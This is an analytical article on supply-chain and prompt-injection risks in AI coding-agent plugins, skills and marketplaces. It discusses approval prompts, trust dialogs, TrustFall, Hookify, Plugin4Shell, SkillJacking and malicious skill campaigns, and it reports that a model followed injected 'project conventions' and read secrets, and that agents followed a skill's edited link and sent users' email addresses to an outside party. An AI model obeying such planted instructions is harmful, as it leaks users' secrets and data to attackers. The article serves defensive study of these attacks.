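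A skill can include a shell command marked so that Claude Code runs it and inserts the output before the model reads the skill. The skill in Anthropic's example inserts the user's uncommitted code changes and tells the model to summarise them. Claude Code never shows a permission prompt for these commands. It normally cancels the skill if the permission rules don't already allow the command, but the same skill's `allowed-tools` field can provide the approval. The model may have chosen to open the skill, but after that neither the model nor the user decides whether the command runs.

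A skill's settings can also register hooks. These take effect when somebody invokes the skill and last for the rest of the session, so a plugin with no hooks folder can still run hooks. Once it does, the argument about the ceiling applies to it too. The shared Agent Skills standard includes `allowed-tools` but not the hooks field, which Anthropic added. A skills-only plugin may therefore be closer to plain text in another client than in Claude Code. A reviewer should read the settings at the top of each skill before the instructions below them.

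How well approval prompts protect against a bad skill also depends on what else is in the package. PromptArmor's *Hijacking Claude Code via Injected Marketplace Plugins* demonstrated that a plugin with a malicious hook could bypass human approval and then steal the user's files through prompt injection.

Even a skill that uses none of these features can do harm if the harmful action looks like the one the user wanted. SentinelOne's *Marketplace Skills and Dependency Hijack in Claude Code* describes an example from Abutbul's *When Your Plugin Starts Picking Your Dependencies* (2026). A harmless-looking plugin from an unofficial marketplace included a skill for managing code libraries. When a developer asked the agent to install a common Python library, the skill redirected the agent to an attacker's source, which supplied a malicious version. The library loaded normally and the sample program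 ran without errors. A permission prompt might not have helped much, since it would have asked the developer to approve an installation they had just requested.

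## What the user is asked to approve

In SentinelOne's example, the developer would have answered a question about a library, but the problem was a plugin they had approved earlier. Claude Code asks for approval at several points, and users can easily confuse these approvals. Adding a marketplace, installing a plugin, trusting a project folder and approving a single action each permit something different.

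### Four separate decisions

| Decision | What it permits | How long it lasts | What Claude Code doesn't ask afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a marketplace | Claude Code can list that catalogue's plugins and fetch the ones the user installs | Until the user removes it | Whether the owner may change the listings |
| Installing a plugin | The plugin's components and its dependencies become active | Until the user disables or uninstalls it | Whether each hook, local server or monitor may run |
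| Trusting a folder | Claude Code loads the project's own settings and components | Saved for that folder | Whether to load them again in later sessions |
| Approving an action | The agent makes one edit or runs one command | Once, or from then on if the user prefers | Whether to repeat an action that the user allowed permanently |

In its guide, Anthropic compares adding a marketplace to adding an app store, since the user can then browse the catalogue but still has to choose what to install. It also warns that marketplaces, like plugins, are "highly trusted components" that can run code with the user's privileges. The warning makes sense because a marketplace owner can add components to other people's plugins, and some marketplace entries fetch their plugin by running a command.

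Claude Code adds Anthropic's official marketplace automatically. According to Anthropic's current guide, a user can also name a new marketplace in the install command. Inside a session, Claude Code then shows the source it found and asks for confirmation. In an ordinary terminal, it adds the marketplace without asking, then installs the plugin. Someone who pastes a one-line command from a web page into a terminal may therefore add a new marketplace while thinking only about the plugin.

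A team can also list marketplaces and plugins in a project's shared settings, and when a colleague trusts the folder, Claude Code offers to install them. Since version 2.1.195, those settings alone can't load a plugin from an outside source, so the colleague still has to agree to the installation. An organisation can remove that choice by turning on a plugin for its members' accounts and marking it as required, which prevents them from turning it off.

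When most people hear that an agent asks first, they probably think of it asking for approval before each action. In what Anthropic calls manual mode, Claude Code asks before it edits a file, runs tests or executes any command outside a built-in set of read-only commands. But by November 2026, manual mode was no longer the usual starting point. Anthropic's security documentation lists auto mode as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. In auto mode, a separate classifier model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Claude Code still asks the user about some actions, and the user's rules for when to ask or refuse still apply.

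This makes the installation decision more important. If Maya keeps the default, the classifier will probably decide whether the agent may run `bump-version`, and she may never see a permission prompt for it. She gets no prompt for the formatter or the session-start hook in either mode.

### The installation screen

Since version 2.1.145, the details pane in Claude Code has included a "Will install" section that lists the plugin's commands, subagents, skills, hooks, MCP servers and language servers. Users can review this list before they choose a scope.

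Anthropic's list of categories for the pane leaves out monitors and the executables in a plugin's `bin/` folder. Omitting monitors is more serious, because Anthropic's plugin reference puts them at the same trust level as hooks, while the executables normally run only when the agent calls them. If the pane matches its documentation, a user could read the whole pane and still not know that the plugin will run a background command in every session.

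The pane also lists skills as skills, so it may not reveal hooks that a skill registers in its own settings.

Before choosing a scope, Maya would see release-helper's two skills, two hooks and two servers, which make up six of her nine components. The pane wouldn't list `bump-version`, and it would probably also omit commit-style's skill and formatter because they belong to a dependency.

The user might see even less for plugins from a local or custom marketplace, where the pane can show "Components will be discovered at installation" instead of the list of components. This is probably because a marketplace entry may only point to files that Claude Code hasn't fetched yet, but the user then has to approve the plugin to find out what is in it. The pane also shows the date of the last update and the estimated token use only for plugins in Anthropic's official marketplace, so users get less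 information about plugins from other sources, which they have more reason to check.

The terminal command skips the pane but gives a careful user a better chance to inspect a plugin before it loads, because loading waits until the next session or a manual reload. With no session open, the user can install the plugin, run `claude plugin details` to get an inventory, read the files in the cache and uninstall it if something looks wrong. This doesn't help with plugins whose installation itself runs a command, and it is more work than most people will do. Kapner writes that most developers run the install command without reading any source code, which is plausible even without a survey.

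Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, describe the underlying problem as a "consent gap". They write A for all the actions available to the agent and D for the actions that a skill declares in its description and optional settings. The user knows about D, plus whatever they have read in the files. Installation, on this account, grants A. The gap is therefore:

A \ D

This means everything the agent can do except what the skill declared. Their example is a skill advertised as a GIF converter, which researchers at the security company Cato used in a December 2025 demonstration. A user would expect the skill to declare that it reads a video and writes an image. It also downloaded and ran the MedusaLocker ransomware, while returning normal-looking output to the agent.

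Li and colleagues write that the grant holds without confirmation of individual actions. That claim is too strong for a client in manual mode, where the agent still has to ask before running most commands. It fits a plugin's hooks and monitors better, because users get no confirmation prompts for those after installation. With a complete list of components, users would know more about what they are approving, but still not everything, because they can't learn all that a hook's script does from its name.

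OpenAI's Codex has a separate review of hooks, so Maya would get a second question there about hooks, the components that most resemble ordinary programs.

A dialog can also contain the right information in a form the user can't read. *TrustFall*, Utevsky's 2026 report for the security company Adversa AI, mentions an attack called DeepJack on the dialog Cursor uses to install MCP servers. A link opens the dialog with the attacker's command already filled in, and the command scrolls out of its field before the user approves it. The attack doesn't need a project folder.

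### Trusting a project folder

A project folder can contain configuration that starts programs, so clients ask the user whether to trust the folder before they load it. Microsoft's *Workspace Trust* explains that if the user declines, VS Code opens the folder in Restricted Mode, which disables or limits AI agents, the terminal, tasks, debugging, workspace settings and extensions. The user can still work, and can read the code before deciding whether to trust the folder from a banner. A similar mode is harder to offer in a terminal agent, which can do little without its AI features.

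Claude Code's prompt is "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" It adds that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files in the folder. Utevsky compared it with the folder prompts of three other command-line agents:

| Client | Warns about MCP servers | Lists each server | Default answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI (Google) | Yes | Yes | Trust |
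| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Gemini CLI gives the user the most information for deciding whether to trust a folder. Google's *Trusted Folders* also describes a `/permissions` command that reopens the dialog for the current folder, which makes the decision fairly easy to revisit. Claude Code's prompt was more informative before version 2.1. It warned that a project's server configuration could execute code, and the user could trust the folder with its MCP servers turned off.

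Claude Code normally saves the user's answer to the trust check for each folder. If the user starts it in their home directory, it keeps the answer only for that session, presumably because trusting a home directory would cover almost all of their files. In June 2026, Anthropic documented that Claude Code skipped the trust check in most non-interactive runs, where nobody is present to answer it.

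### Files that acted before the prompt

A trust prompt protects the user only if nothing in the folder takes effect first. Claude Code has got this order wrong several times.

One flaw, CVE-2025-59536, let a malicious repository run code before the trust dialog appeared. Pluto Security gives it a severity of 8.8 out of 10. The security company Check Point reported it, and Anthropic fixed it in version 1.0.111. Accounts differ on how the code ran. Utevsky attributes it to MCP servers that the project's settings had approved in advance, while Li and colleagues describe hooks that ran shell commands when the agent started. Pluto lists a hook flaw under a separate advisory from August 2025, which fits Utevsky's account better.

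CVE-2026-21852, from January 2026, let a project's settings file change the address to which Claude Code sent its requests, so the attacker didn't need to run a program. When a user opened the folder, Claude Code sent the attacker's server the user's API key, which gives access to their Anthropic account, before the user could decline to trust the folder.

Version 2.0.65 fixed the flaw, but accounts of the fix differ. According to Pluto, Claude Code now delays all network requests until the user accepts the dialog. Utevsky reports that Anthropic blocked project files from changing the address. Either change would protect a user who declines, but only the block would also protect one who accepts, because a delayed request would still go to the attacker once the user accepted.

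In March 2026, Anthropic fixed another flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-33068. A project could turn on the mode that bypasses permission prompts, which made Claude Code skip the trust dialog as well. Nobody seems to dispute that these were bugs, but people disagree about what a project should be allowed to do once the user has accepted the trust dialog.

### What one keypress can start

Utevsky's attack, also called TrustFall, uses two small configuration files in a repository. One defines an MCP server, and the other approves that server on the user's behalf. A developer clones the repository, starts Claude Code and accepts the folder prompt, where "Yes" is already selected. Claude Code then starts the server with the developer's full access, before the agent has read a request or called a tool. The attacker can put the whole program in the configuration file, so a scan for suspicious scripts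 may find nothing.

Utevsky tested Claude Code version 2.1.129 in detail and then found that Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI could start a project's servers in the same way. The version of the demonstration for developers' machines only opens the calculator. SecurityWeek's coverage of the findings, *AI Coding Agents Could Fuel Next Supply Chain Crisis*, describes a more alarming start, in which Claude Code itself finds and downloads the malicious repository during a task. In Adversa's own account, the developer downloads it and so has at least chosen the project.

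Automated runs are more exposed because they show no approval dialog. Many teams use Anthropic's official GitHub Action to run Claude Code on proposed code changes, and Utevsky found that the action enabled a project's servers automatically. A stranger could therefore propose a change containing a malicious server and have it run with any passwords and keys available to that job.

Anthropic declined the report as outside its threat model, saying that a user who trusts a folder consents to the project's full configuration, including its servers. Utevsky accepts that Anthropic can draw the boundary there but argues that the dialog doesn't tell users what they are consenting to. A reasonable person could read "trust this folder" as permission to work on the files inside it, but the server can also read the developer's keys, shell history and other projects.

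Claude Code's treatment of another setting supports Utevsky. If a project tries to turn off permission prompts, Claude Code shows a separate warning in red text, and the default answer is "No, exit". That setting lets the agent use its built-in tools without asking, but any harm still depends on what the agent does. A setting that approves a server starts the attacker's program immediately, yet Claude Code showed no extra warning for it. Anthropic replied that the two settings operate on different surfaces and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence. This may explain how the difference arose, but it doesn't justify giving users less warning about the server.

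By November 2026, Anthropic's documentation described a separate approval prompt for servers in a project's configuration, though some sessions skip it. A separate prompt is useful only if files in the repository can't approve the servers for the user. Anthropic also states that some settings committed to a repository take effect only after the user trusts the folder, and that a few never take effect from a repository. That delay would not have stopped TrustFall, which runs after the user accepts.

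The software company LangChain has a stricter design for its agent tools. According to LangChain's *load mcp server trust lists*, approvals for a project's servers must come from the user's own configuration or environment, so files in a repository can't supply them. According to LangChain's *add enabled project mcp servers*, the software stores each approval with a fingerprint of the server's definition and asks the user again if the definition changes. Each member of a team would have to approve the shared servers once, but that seems a small inconvenience compared with letting an attacker approve their own program.

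### The Hookify test

Hookify is a plugin from Anthropic's official marketplace. It reads rule files from the user's project and passes their content to the model through a channel for system messages, which the model treats as more trustworthy than ordinary text. Pluto Security considered an attack in which someone writes a malicious rule file, puts it in a repository, and waits for a person with Hookify installed to open that repository.

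Pluto wrote five payloads that looked like harmless project conventions and tested them on Claude Opus 4.6. The model followed all five and flagged none as prompt injection. During the tests, it dumped environment variables and read `.env.local`, a file where developers often keep local secrets. Pluto calls this a leak in its summary but doesn't describe the model sending the secrets to an outside server.

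Anthropic closed the report as working as designed. It replied that the directory trust dialog is the security boundary, and that once the user accepts it, Claude Code has "intentionally loaded" the project's configuration. That configuration includes hooks, Hookify rules and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for the agent.

A good argument for Anthropic's position is that Hookify adds little to the danger of trusting a malicious repository. An attacker who can add a Hookify rule to a repository can presumably also add a hook, which can run a shell command once the user trusts the folder, without having to persuade a model. The attacker could also put the same instructions in CLAUDE.md, which works even for users who don't have Hookify. Pluto could have tested this argument by placing the five payloads in CLAUDE.md and comparing the results, but its guide includes no such comparison.

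Pluto's argument is stronger when the attacker has less control. A team might review hooks carefully, because they are programs, but approve a short text file about project conventions with little scrutiny. The user also installed Hookify because it came from Anthropic, and later trusted a folder because they wanted to work on it. They could make both decisions without learning that text from the folder would reach the model through a trusted channel. Anthropic's boundary is clear enough to an engineer who knows what Claude Code loads, but most people who see the dialog don't know that.

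The test is good evidence that the attack can work but weak evidence of how often it would, partly because it used only five payloads. Even if such payloads worked only 55% of the time, all five would succeed in about one test in twenty. Pluto chose the payloads itself and doesn't report how many times it ran each one, and other models may respond differently. Pluto also has a commercial interest in the result, because the same guide promotes ClaudeSec, its service for rating the risk of Claude connectors.

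### Would more prompts help?

Research on phone apps gives some reason to doubt that asking users about each component separately would work. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) examined the screen that at the time listed an app's permissions before installation, using an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of another 25. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions while installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

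That screen resembled Claude Code's "Will install" list. It appeared once, just before installation, and the user had to accept everything or give up the app. Developers probably understand hooks and servers better than phone owners understood permissions in 2012. But Android's list described what an app could reach, while Claude Code's list only names the plugin's parts, so even a developer who knows what a hook is can't tell from the pane what this one does.

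Frequent prompts create a different problem, habituation, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop reading them. If Claude Code asked Maya before each run of the formatter and the agent made 60 edits in a day, she would get 60 identical questions and learn to press Enter long before one of them mattered. Anthropic's list of Claude Code security features includes measures against prompt fatigue, such as letting users permanently allow specific commands. Auto mode goes further by giving most of the decisions to a classifier. That may well be safer than relying on a tired user, but the classifier reviews the agent's actions, so it does not replace a decision about what the client may run.

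A single approval also has advantages. Asking once about release-helper, instead of nine times about its parts, gives Maya a better reason to read the question. A bundle also gives reviewers one version to inspect. Felt and colleagues found that a notable minority of users noticed and understood permission warnings, and a few such people can protect many others by reporting a bad plugin. This is easier when everyone has the same parts than when each user has approved a different selection.

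A single approval also lets the user disable the whole plugin if it behaves strangely, without remembering which hooks and servers came with it. In Claude Code, leftover dependencies and running monitors make this less reliable than it should be, but with separate approvals the user would have to find and disable each component. Removing a marketplace uninstalls every plugin that came from it, after Claude Code lists them and asks for confirmation.

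Partial approval can make a plugin more dangerous. Suppose Maya installed release-helper in Codex and used its skills but never reviewed its hooks. Her agent could then prepare releases without the check for failed tests, while she could reasonably think the check was running. She would also have avoided running a program with full access to her account, which may matter more if she doesn't know the author.

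A more useful change would improve the question without asking it more often. Claude Code could fetch the files before showing the pane, so every plugin has a list. The pane could include monitors and dependencies, and put everything that starts without the model at the top. Maya would still decide once, but she would know that the changelog skill comes with five things that start on their own.

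## How approval carries over to code the user never saw

Even a complete installation screen would describe release-helper only as it was on the day Maya approved it. Her approval has no end date, and while it lasts, at least five kinds of change can affect what runs on her machine or what her agent reads:

- The author of release-helper publishes a new version.
- A dependency changes, such as the commit-style plugin or the code library that the build server uses.
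- Somebody else gains control of the repository that the plugin comes from.
- The deployment company changes what its remote server returns.
- A skill sends the agent to a web page, and the page's owner edits it.

A new version of release-helper puts new files on Maya's machine, where she could at least compare them with the old ones. She has no files to compare when a remote server changes. The server's operator can change its answers and also the descriptions of its tools, which the model uses to decide when to call each tool.

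### Version strings, commits and automatic updates

Claude Code can distinguish versions of a plugin by version string or by commit identifier. A version string, such as 1.4.0, is a label that the author types into the manifest. A commit identifier is a 40-character code for one commit, or saved change to the source. Git, the version-control system behind most plugin repositories, calculates it from the files and their history, so changing even one character in a file gives the resulting commit a different identifier.

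According to Anthropic's plugin reference, if a plugin's author has set a version string, existing users get an update only when that string changes. Authors can therefore save unfinished work to the same repository without sending it to existing users, but two copies with the same version can contain different files. Suppose release-helper's author rewrites a hook and leaves the version at 1.4.0. Maya keeps her old copy, while a colleague who installs the plugin that afternoon gets the new hook under the same version number.

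Whether updates arrive automatically depends on the marketplace. Anthropic's July 2026 guide gives these defaults:

| Marketplace | Automatic updates by default |
|---|---|
| Official Anthropic marketplaces | On |
| Third-party marketplaces | Off |
| Local marketplaces, for development | Off |

Users can change the setting for each marketplace, and an administrator can turn updates on for an organisation's marketplace without asking each member.

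Claude Code checks for updates after a session starts, with a random delay of up to ten minutes. It saves any new files to disk and shows a notification suggesting a reload. Unless the user reloads, the current session continues with the old version, and the new one first runs in the next session. The guide describes no second approval, even if the new version adds a hook to a plugin that previously had only skills. Codex has a separate review for hooks, but it may miss some changes because the definition that the user trusts can name a script, which the author can edit without changing the definition.

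The defaults make sense if Anthropic supervises its own catalogue more closely than it can supervise others. But turning updates off also blocks fixes. Someone who installed Vercel's plugin in the spring and never updated it could still be running the version that sent Vercel the text of their shell commands.

Users who set the environment variable `DISABLE_AUTOUPDATER` to freeze their plugins also stop updates to Claude Code, including security fixes. The per-marketplace setting is safer because it doesn't affect Claude Code's updates.

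### Where Red Hat's warning applies

Red Hat's August 2026 guide warned that plugin updates come with "no version pinning, no content hash". This is true of some marketplaces, but not all. Anthropic's July 2026 guide describes a community marketplace that pins each plugin to a specific commit.

If a marketplace entry gives only the address of a Git repository, Claude Code takes whatever is on the repository's default branch. Red Hat's warning applies here, because anyone who reruns the install command gets the branch as it is at that moment, including any malicious commit added five minutes earlier. Such entries are probably common in small marketplaces that authors run for their own plugins.

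The owner of a marketplace can instead pin a plugin to a commit by adding the commit's identifier to the plugin's entry, so that the client installs only that version. Anthropic does this for every plugin in the community marketplace, which users have to add by hand. Because Git calculates the identifier from the files, it also serves as the content hash that Red Hat says is missing. Anthropic's guide doesn't say that every plugin in the official marketplace is pinned, so some may not be. The guide also doesn't make clear whether the community marketplace counts as official or third-party for automatic updates.

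A pin in a catalogue restricts the plugin's author but not the catalogue's owner, who can replace the pinned commit with a newer one at any time. Users with automatic updates then get the newer commit. Maya's copy can therefore still change, but someone other than the author can review the change first. How much this protects her depends on whether anyone does review it.

Red Hat suggests that authors whose plugins have no pin publish releases from tags, which are names attached to particular commits, and direct users to a tag instead of the default branch. Tags are an improvement, but anyone with enough access to the repository can move one to a different commit, so Red Hat also tells maintainers to protect them. According to Phoenix Security's *Trivy GitHub Actions Supply Chain Compromise*, attackers moved 75 of the 76 version tags on the GitHub action for Trivy, a widely used security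 scanner, to commits that stole credentials. A project that referred to the action by one of those tags would have run the malicious code, which it could have avoided by using the identifier of an earlier commit instead.

### Plugin4Shell

A pin works only if the client checks which files it received. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, reported that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit from Git without checking that they had received it.

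The assumption was unsafe because Git also finds versions by name, and the owner of a repository chooses the names. An owner could pick a name that Git confused with the pinned commit, and the client would then install different files while still reporting the pinned version. Gemini CLI had a slightly different flaw in how it handled names, with the same result. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the fix takes one line of code, which compares the commit on disk with the pin and stops the installation if they differ.

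To exploit the flaw, an attacker has to control the plugin's repository, for example as a dishonest author or with a maintainer's stolen password. The client also has to fetch the plugin again, because the flaw doesn't alter files already on disk. AIR's headline refers to millions of affected agents and calls the flaw "zero click", but *Plugin4Shell* (Sakis, 2026) specifies that the attack needs no click only when automatic updates are on. In Claude Code, they are on for the official marketplaces and any others where a user or administrator has enabled them.

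AIR acknowledges that a marketplace could block the main version of the attack by accepting only hosts that reject names that look like commit identifiers, which in practice means accepting only GitHub. Claude Code, Codex and Copilot users whose plugins all came from GitHub were presumably safe from it, though the restriction wouldn't have helped Gemini CLI users. The "millions" probably refers to users of the four clients, and fewer of them must have had an exposed plugin. AIR also has a commercial interest here, and its post says the flaw did not affect customers of its own marketplace and filter.

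Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's claims with the vendors' own pages on 27 September and found the following:

| Client | Fixed version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, from 16 June 2026 | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR; the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists the new check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None reported | No changelog entry describes a check |
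| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google is retiring it for most users and moved consumers to Antigravity CLI in June |

Google told AIR in August that it had deprecated Gemini CLI and would not patch it. Anyone still using it would be safer moving to another client, or at least no longer installing or updating plugins. GitHub's documentation describes a pinned Copilot installation as unaffected by changes to the repository's branches, but this is true only if the client checks the commit, and by late September there was no sign that Copilot did.

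AIR told all four vendors about the flaw in June. As of 18 September, none had published an advisory, and the flaw had no CVE number, the identifier many companies use to track security problems. A company that relies on release notes to decide when to update would have had no reason to hurry to Claude Code 2.1.179. Anthropic had some excuse for saying little over the summer, since a public note could have helped attackers target the other three clients, but it no longer had that excuse once AIR published the details.

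### Repositories that change hands

AIR's write-up also summarises an earlier study, *SkillJacking*, about taking over the repositories behind skills that people already use. AIR reports that this affected 925 skills and 134,000 agents.

An attacker can sometimes take over a source without stealing a password. Catalogues usually identify a source by its address, which includes the owner's account name. If the owner renames or deletes the account, someone else may be able to register the old name and put new files at the same address. The catalogue entry looks the same as before, so the new files benefit from the original owner's good reputation.

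In this situation a commit pin protects the user, provided the client verifies it. The new owner can't produce different files with the old commit identifier, so the installation fails instead of delivering malicious code. The failure might also prompt somebody to ask what happened to the repository. Plugin4Shell was serious because it removed this protection when an attacker controlled the repository.

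The figure of 134,000 agents is how many an attacker might have reached if every one of them had updated. An agent with one of the 925 skills was exposed to whatever a new owner might publish, but it would not run anything new until it fetched the skill again. The figure comes from AIR alone.

### The skill that never changed

In an experiment it published in June 2026, AIR got harmful instructions past a skill review without altering the skill afterwards. AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to interview users about their brand and build them a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars and 156 skills, then promoted it with an Instagram ad. AIR said the preparation took under an hour.

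Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, found no malicious line in the skill's text. The skill instructs the agent to read Stitch's documentation before starting, treat it as the "ground truth", install anything missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that an honest author would write much the same for a new tool whose documentation changes every few weeks. The problem was one link at the end of the file. Its address contained the word "stitch" but belonged to AIR, not Google.

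After the marketplace accepted the skill, AIR changed the page it linked to. Agents that followed the new instructions sent AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. AIR says more than 26,000 agents did this, some of them on corporate accounts. It also says every scanner it tried had rated the skill safe, which is unsurprising because the harmful instructions were not in the file.

Hoppe checked the skill file, the submission and the marketplace's review, which were all public on GitHub, so there is good evidence that a popular marketplace accepted a skill with a misleading link. But The Hacker News (2026) cautions that there is only AIR's word for the number of agents. AIR's September post says it "seized control of over 26,000 agents", which is a stronger claim than saying it collected email addresses. A real attacker could have asked for much more, such as a private key, and some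 agents would surely have complied. But others might have refused, or their clients might have asked the user first, so a more damaging request would probably have succeeded less often.

A skill's author could avoid the live link by copying the documentation into the package, where a reviewer could read it and a pin would cover it. But the copy would go out of date, and an agent working from old instructions might install an obsolete version or fail to connect. This matters little for a tool that rarely changes, but it could make a skill for a new tool useless within a month or two, so many authors will reasonably prefer the link. Hoppe recommends that people write their own skills, which is practical for a changelog procedure but doesn't help much with a deployment server.

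### Clones that turned malicious

AIR's experiment was harmless by design, but criminals have used a similar delay. In August 2026, Zenity Labs reported a campaign on skills.sh, Vercel's public registry of skills. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, attackers copied existing skills and published them under similar names. The copies behaved normally until large numbers of people had installed them. The attackers then added instructions that made agents collect and send back cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give access to remote machines), database passwords and similar secrets.

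The waiting period defeats the precaution many careful people take of trying something out for a few weeks before relying on it. Someone who read one of these skills on the first day would have correctly found nothing wrong. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that somebody had reserved, apparently for later attacks.

Vercel and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity's report, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*. This didn't delete the copies on users' machines. Each user had to find out about the problem and remove the skill by hand, and someone who had installed it months earlier for one afternoon's work may well have forgotten about it.

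### Installs, agents and victims

Zenity counted more than 1.7 million installs for one family of these skills. TechRadar notes that this figure counts total installs, not users, and that Zenity couldn't say how many people the attack had harmed. One person may install several skills from a family on several machines. In a hypothetical case where each user installed ten skills on each of two machines, 1.7 million installs would come from 85,000 people. Many of the installs must also date from before the attackers added the malicious instructions, and those copies would have stayed harmless until somebody updated them.

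A more recent campaign, TrojanPony, has a similar problem. *TrojanPony Hid Windows Malware in Fake AI Coding Skills* (Faisal, 2026) describes fully working copies of popular skills that also installed credential-stealing malware. AIR, which discovered the campaign, counted 487 repositories. *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (IT之家, 2026) breaks that number down into 413 forks (copies that GitHub accounts had made of the malicious skills), 51 repositories connected to a fake PC version of *GTA VI*, three fraudulent desktop apps, and 20 repositories that the attackers had compromised and that belonged to legitimate developers. Only those 20, about 4% of the total, were repositories that people might have had good reason to trust before the attack.

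| Finding | Figure | What the figure counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR's brand-landingpage skill | Over 26,000 | Agents that AIR says it reached | How many separate people they belonged to |
| AIR's repository takeovers | 134,000 | Agents that AIR links to 925 skills | How many fetched anything from a new owner |
| Zenity's largest skill family | 1.7 million | Installs, including repeats | How many machines had the malicious version, and how many lost secrets |
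| TrojanPony | 487 | Repositories, mostly forks | How many machines the malware infected |

The companies behind these figures all sell protection against the threats they describe. That doesn't make the figures wrong, and these firms are often the only ones looking. But the strongest evidence here is about how the attacks work, rather than how widespread they are. Hoppe could open the skill that a marketplace had accepted, and Digital Matters could find OpenAI's fix in the changelog, but neither check would show how many people had been robbed.

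### What a pin can guarantee

If the client verifies it, a commit pin guarantees that the user gets the same files as everyone else who installs that commit, including anyone who reviewed it. The guarantee covers only some of the ways in which release-helper can change:

| Change | Does a verified commit pin prevent it? |
|---|---|
| New version of the plugin | Yes, until the catalogue's owner moves the pin |
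| Changed dependency | Only if the dependency has its own pin |
| New owner of the repository | Yes, though the installation may fail |
| Different answers from a remote server | No |
| Edited web page | No |

Pinning release-helper doesn't fix the version of its dependency commit-style, which has its own entry and author. It also doesn't fix the version of a code library that the build server downloads when it starts, unless the server's author has recorded the exact version, for example in a package manager's lockfile.

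Pinning a plugin to a commit doesn't make its files safe. If the commit contains a malicious hook or a mistake, every user gets it and keeps it until the catalogue's owner moves the pin. Someone therefore has to read the files before pinning them, and keep checking afterwards whether the plugin needs a fix.

For remote content, a reviewer can at best note every outside address in the plugin and ask who controls it. This would have caught brand-landingpage only if the reviewer knew the real address of Google's tool. The file was still in the marketplace's repository when Hoppe examined the skill in September, three months after AIR had revealed the trick. A pin to that version would have delivered exactly the text the marketplace had approved, including the link to AIR's page.

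## Comparison with browser and editor extensions

A verified commit pin fixes which files a plugin contains, but it doesn't limit what those files can do. Browsers have long limited what their add-ons can do. Like a plugin, a Chrome extension can come from a stranger and change after the user approves it, but it can use only the permissions that its manifest declares and the browser grants.

### How Chrome confines an extension

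Chrome runs an extension's code in a sandbox, separate from the rest of the machine, so the extension can't start a shell command or look through the user's home directory. It has to go through functions that the browser provides, and the browser can refuse a request. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares five kinds of add-on and lists only browser extensions as running sandboxed code. It lists editor plugins, npm packages (JavaScript libraries), MCP servers and agent skills as having full access.

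*Extension Permissions*, from the documentation for Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, describes two main kinds of permission. API permissions give access to browser functions, such as reading cookies or the browsing history, and host permissions give access to particular websites. Chrome warns the user about most of these at installation, but not about some that its developers consider relatively harmless, such as permission to store the extension's own data.

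An author can make a permission optional, so that the extension requests it only when the user first needs a feature that uses it. The `activeTab` permission gives the extension temporary access to the current page, until the user closes the tab or goes to another page. Google's *Permission warning guidelines* recommend both, partly because users are more likely to install an extension that asks for less.

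Chromium works out what an extension can do at any moment with this formula:

active permissions ∩ (required permissions ∪ optional permissions)

The symbol ∩ means intersection, which keeps only the permissions found in both sets. The active permissions are the ones the extension currently holds, and the other two sets come from its manifest. If the user has restricted the extension to certain sites, Chromium also intersects the result with those sites. A plugin's powers are instead the union of what its components can do, and most clients have no list of permitted powers to intersect with that union.

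Google also restricts where an extension's code can come from. Extensions could once load scripts from any web address, so a developer could change an extension after the store had reviewed it. Under the current extension platform, according to Google's *Manifest V3*, an extension can execute only JavaScript that is in its package and subject to review by the Chrome Web Store. Google's *Improving security in Manifest V3* lists a few exceptions, mostly for debugging tools.

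### An update that asks for more

Suppose Maya had installed a Chrome extension to write her changelogs. Version 1 requests access to GitHub, and she accepts the warning. Version 2 can also publish the changelog on the deployment company's website, so the author adds that site to the manifest. When the update arrives, Chrome compares the permissions it requests with those Maya has already granted and disables the extension until she accepts the new one.

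This sometimes surprises extension developers too. Idrees (2025), in *My extension is getting disabled when I do an update*, complained to a Chromium mailing list that Chrome had disabled an extension even though the update requested no new permissions. Oliver Dunk replied that the release had added `http://localhost:3000/*`, an address for a program on the user's machine. The address was probably left over from testing. Idrees worried that a small bug fix could one day disable the extension for thousands of users. That is a real drawback, but in this case Chrome had caught a change that the developer had missed.

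When an extension updates, Chrome compares permission warnings, so an extension can gain some permissions without the user being asked again. For example, an extension that can read the browsing history can add access to the list of most-visited sites, because the browsing history warning already covers it. Chrome also keeps a record of past approvals. If version 1 has a permission, version 2 drops it and version 3 restores it, Chrome won't disable the extension for anyone who installed version 1.

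In a discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker, Firefox developers considered leaving the old version of an extension running until the user accepted the new one, instead of disabling the extension. One of them objected that this would leave many users on outdated versions, and added that disabling would weed out extensions that people didn't care enough about to click once.

### Whether agent clients ask again

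If an update to the release-helper plugin adds a hook or a local server, Claude Code treats it like any other update. For updates, Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces* mentions only a notice suggesting a reload.

Codex's review of hooks also applies to updates. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex records the user's trust against a hash, a fingerprint calculated from the hook's definition, so new and changed hooks need review. This is stricter than Chrome in one way, because even a change to the definition that gives the hook no new power triggers a review.

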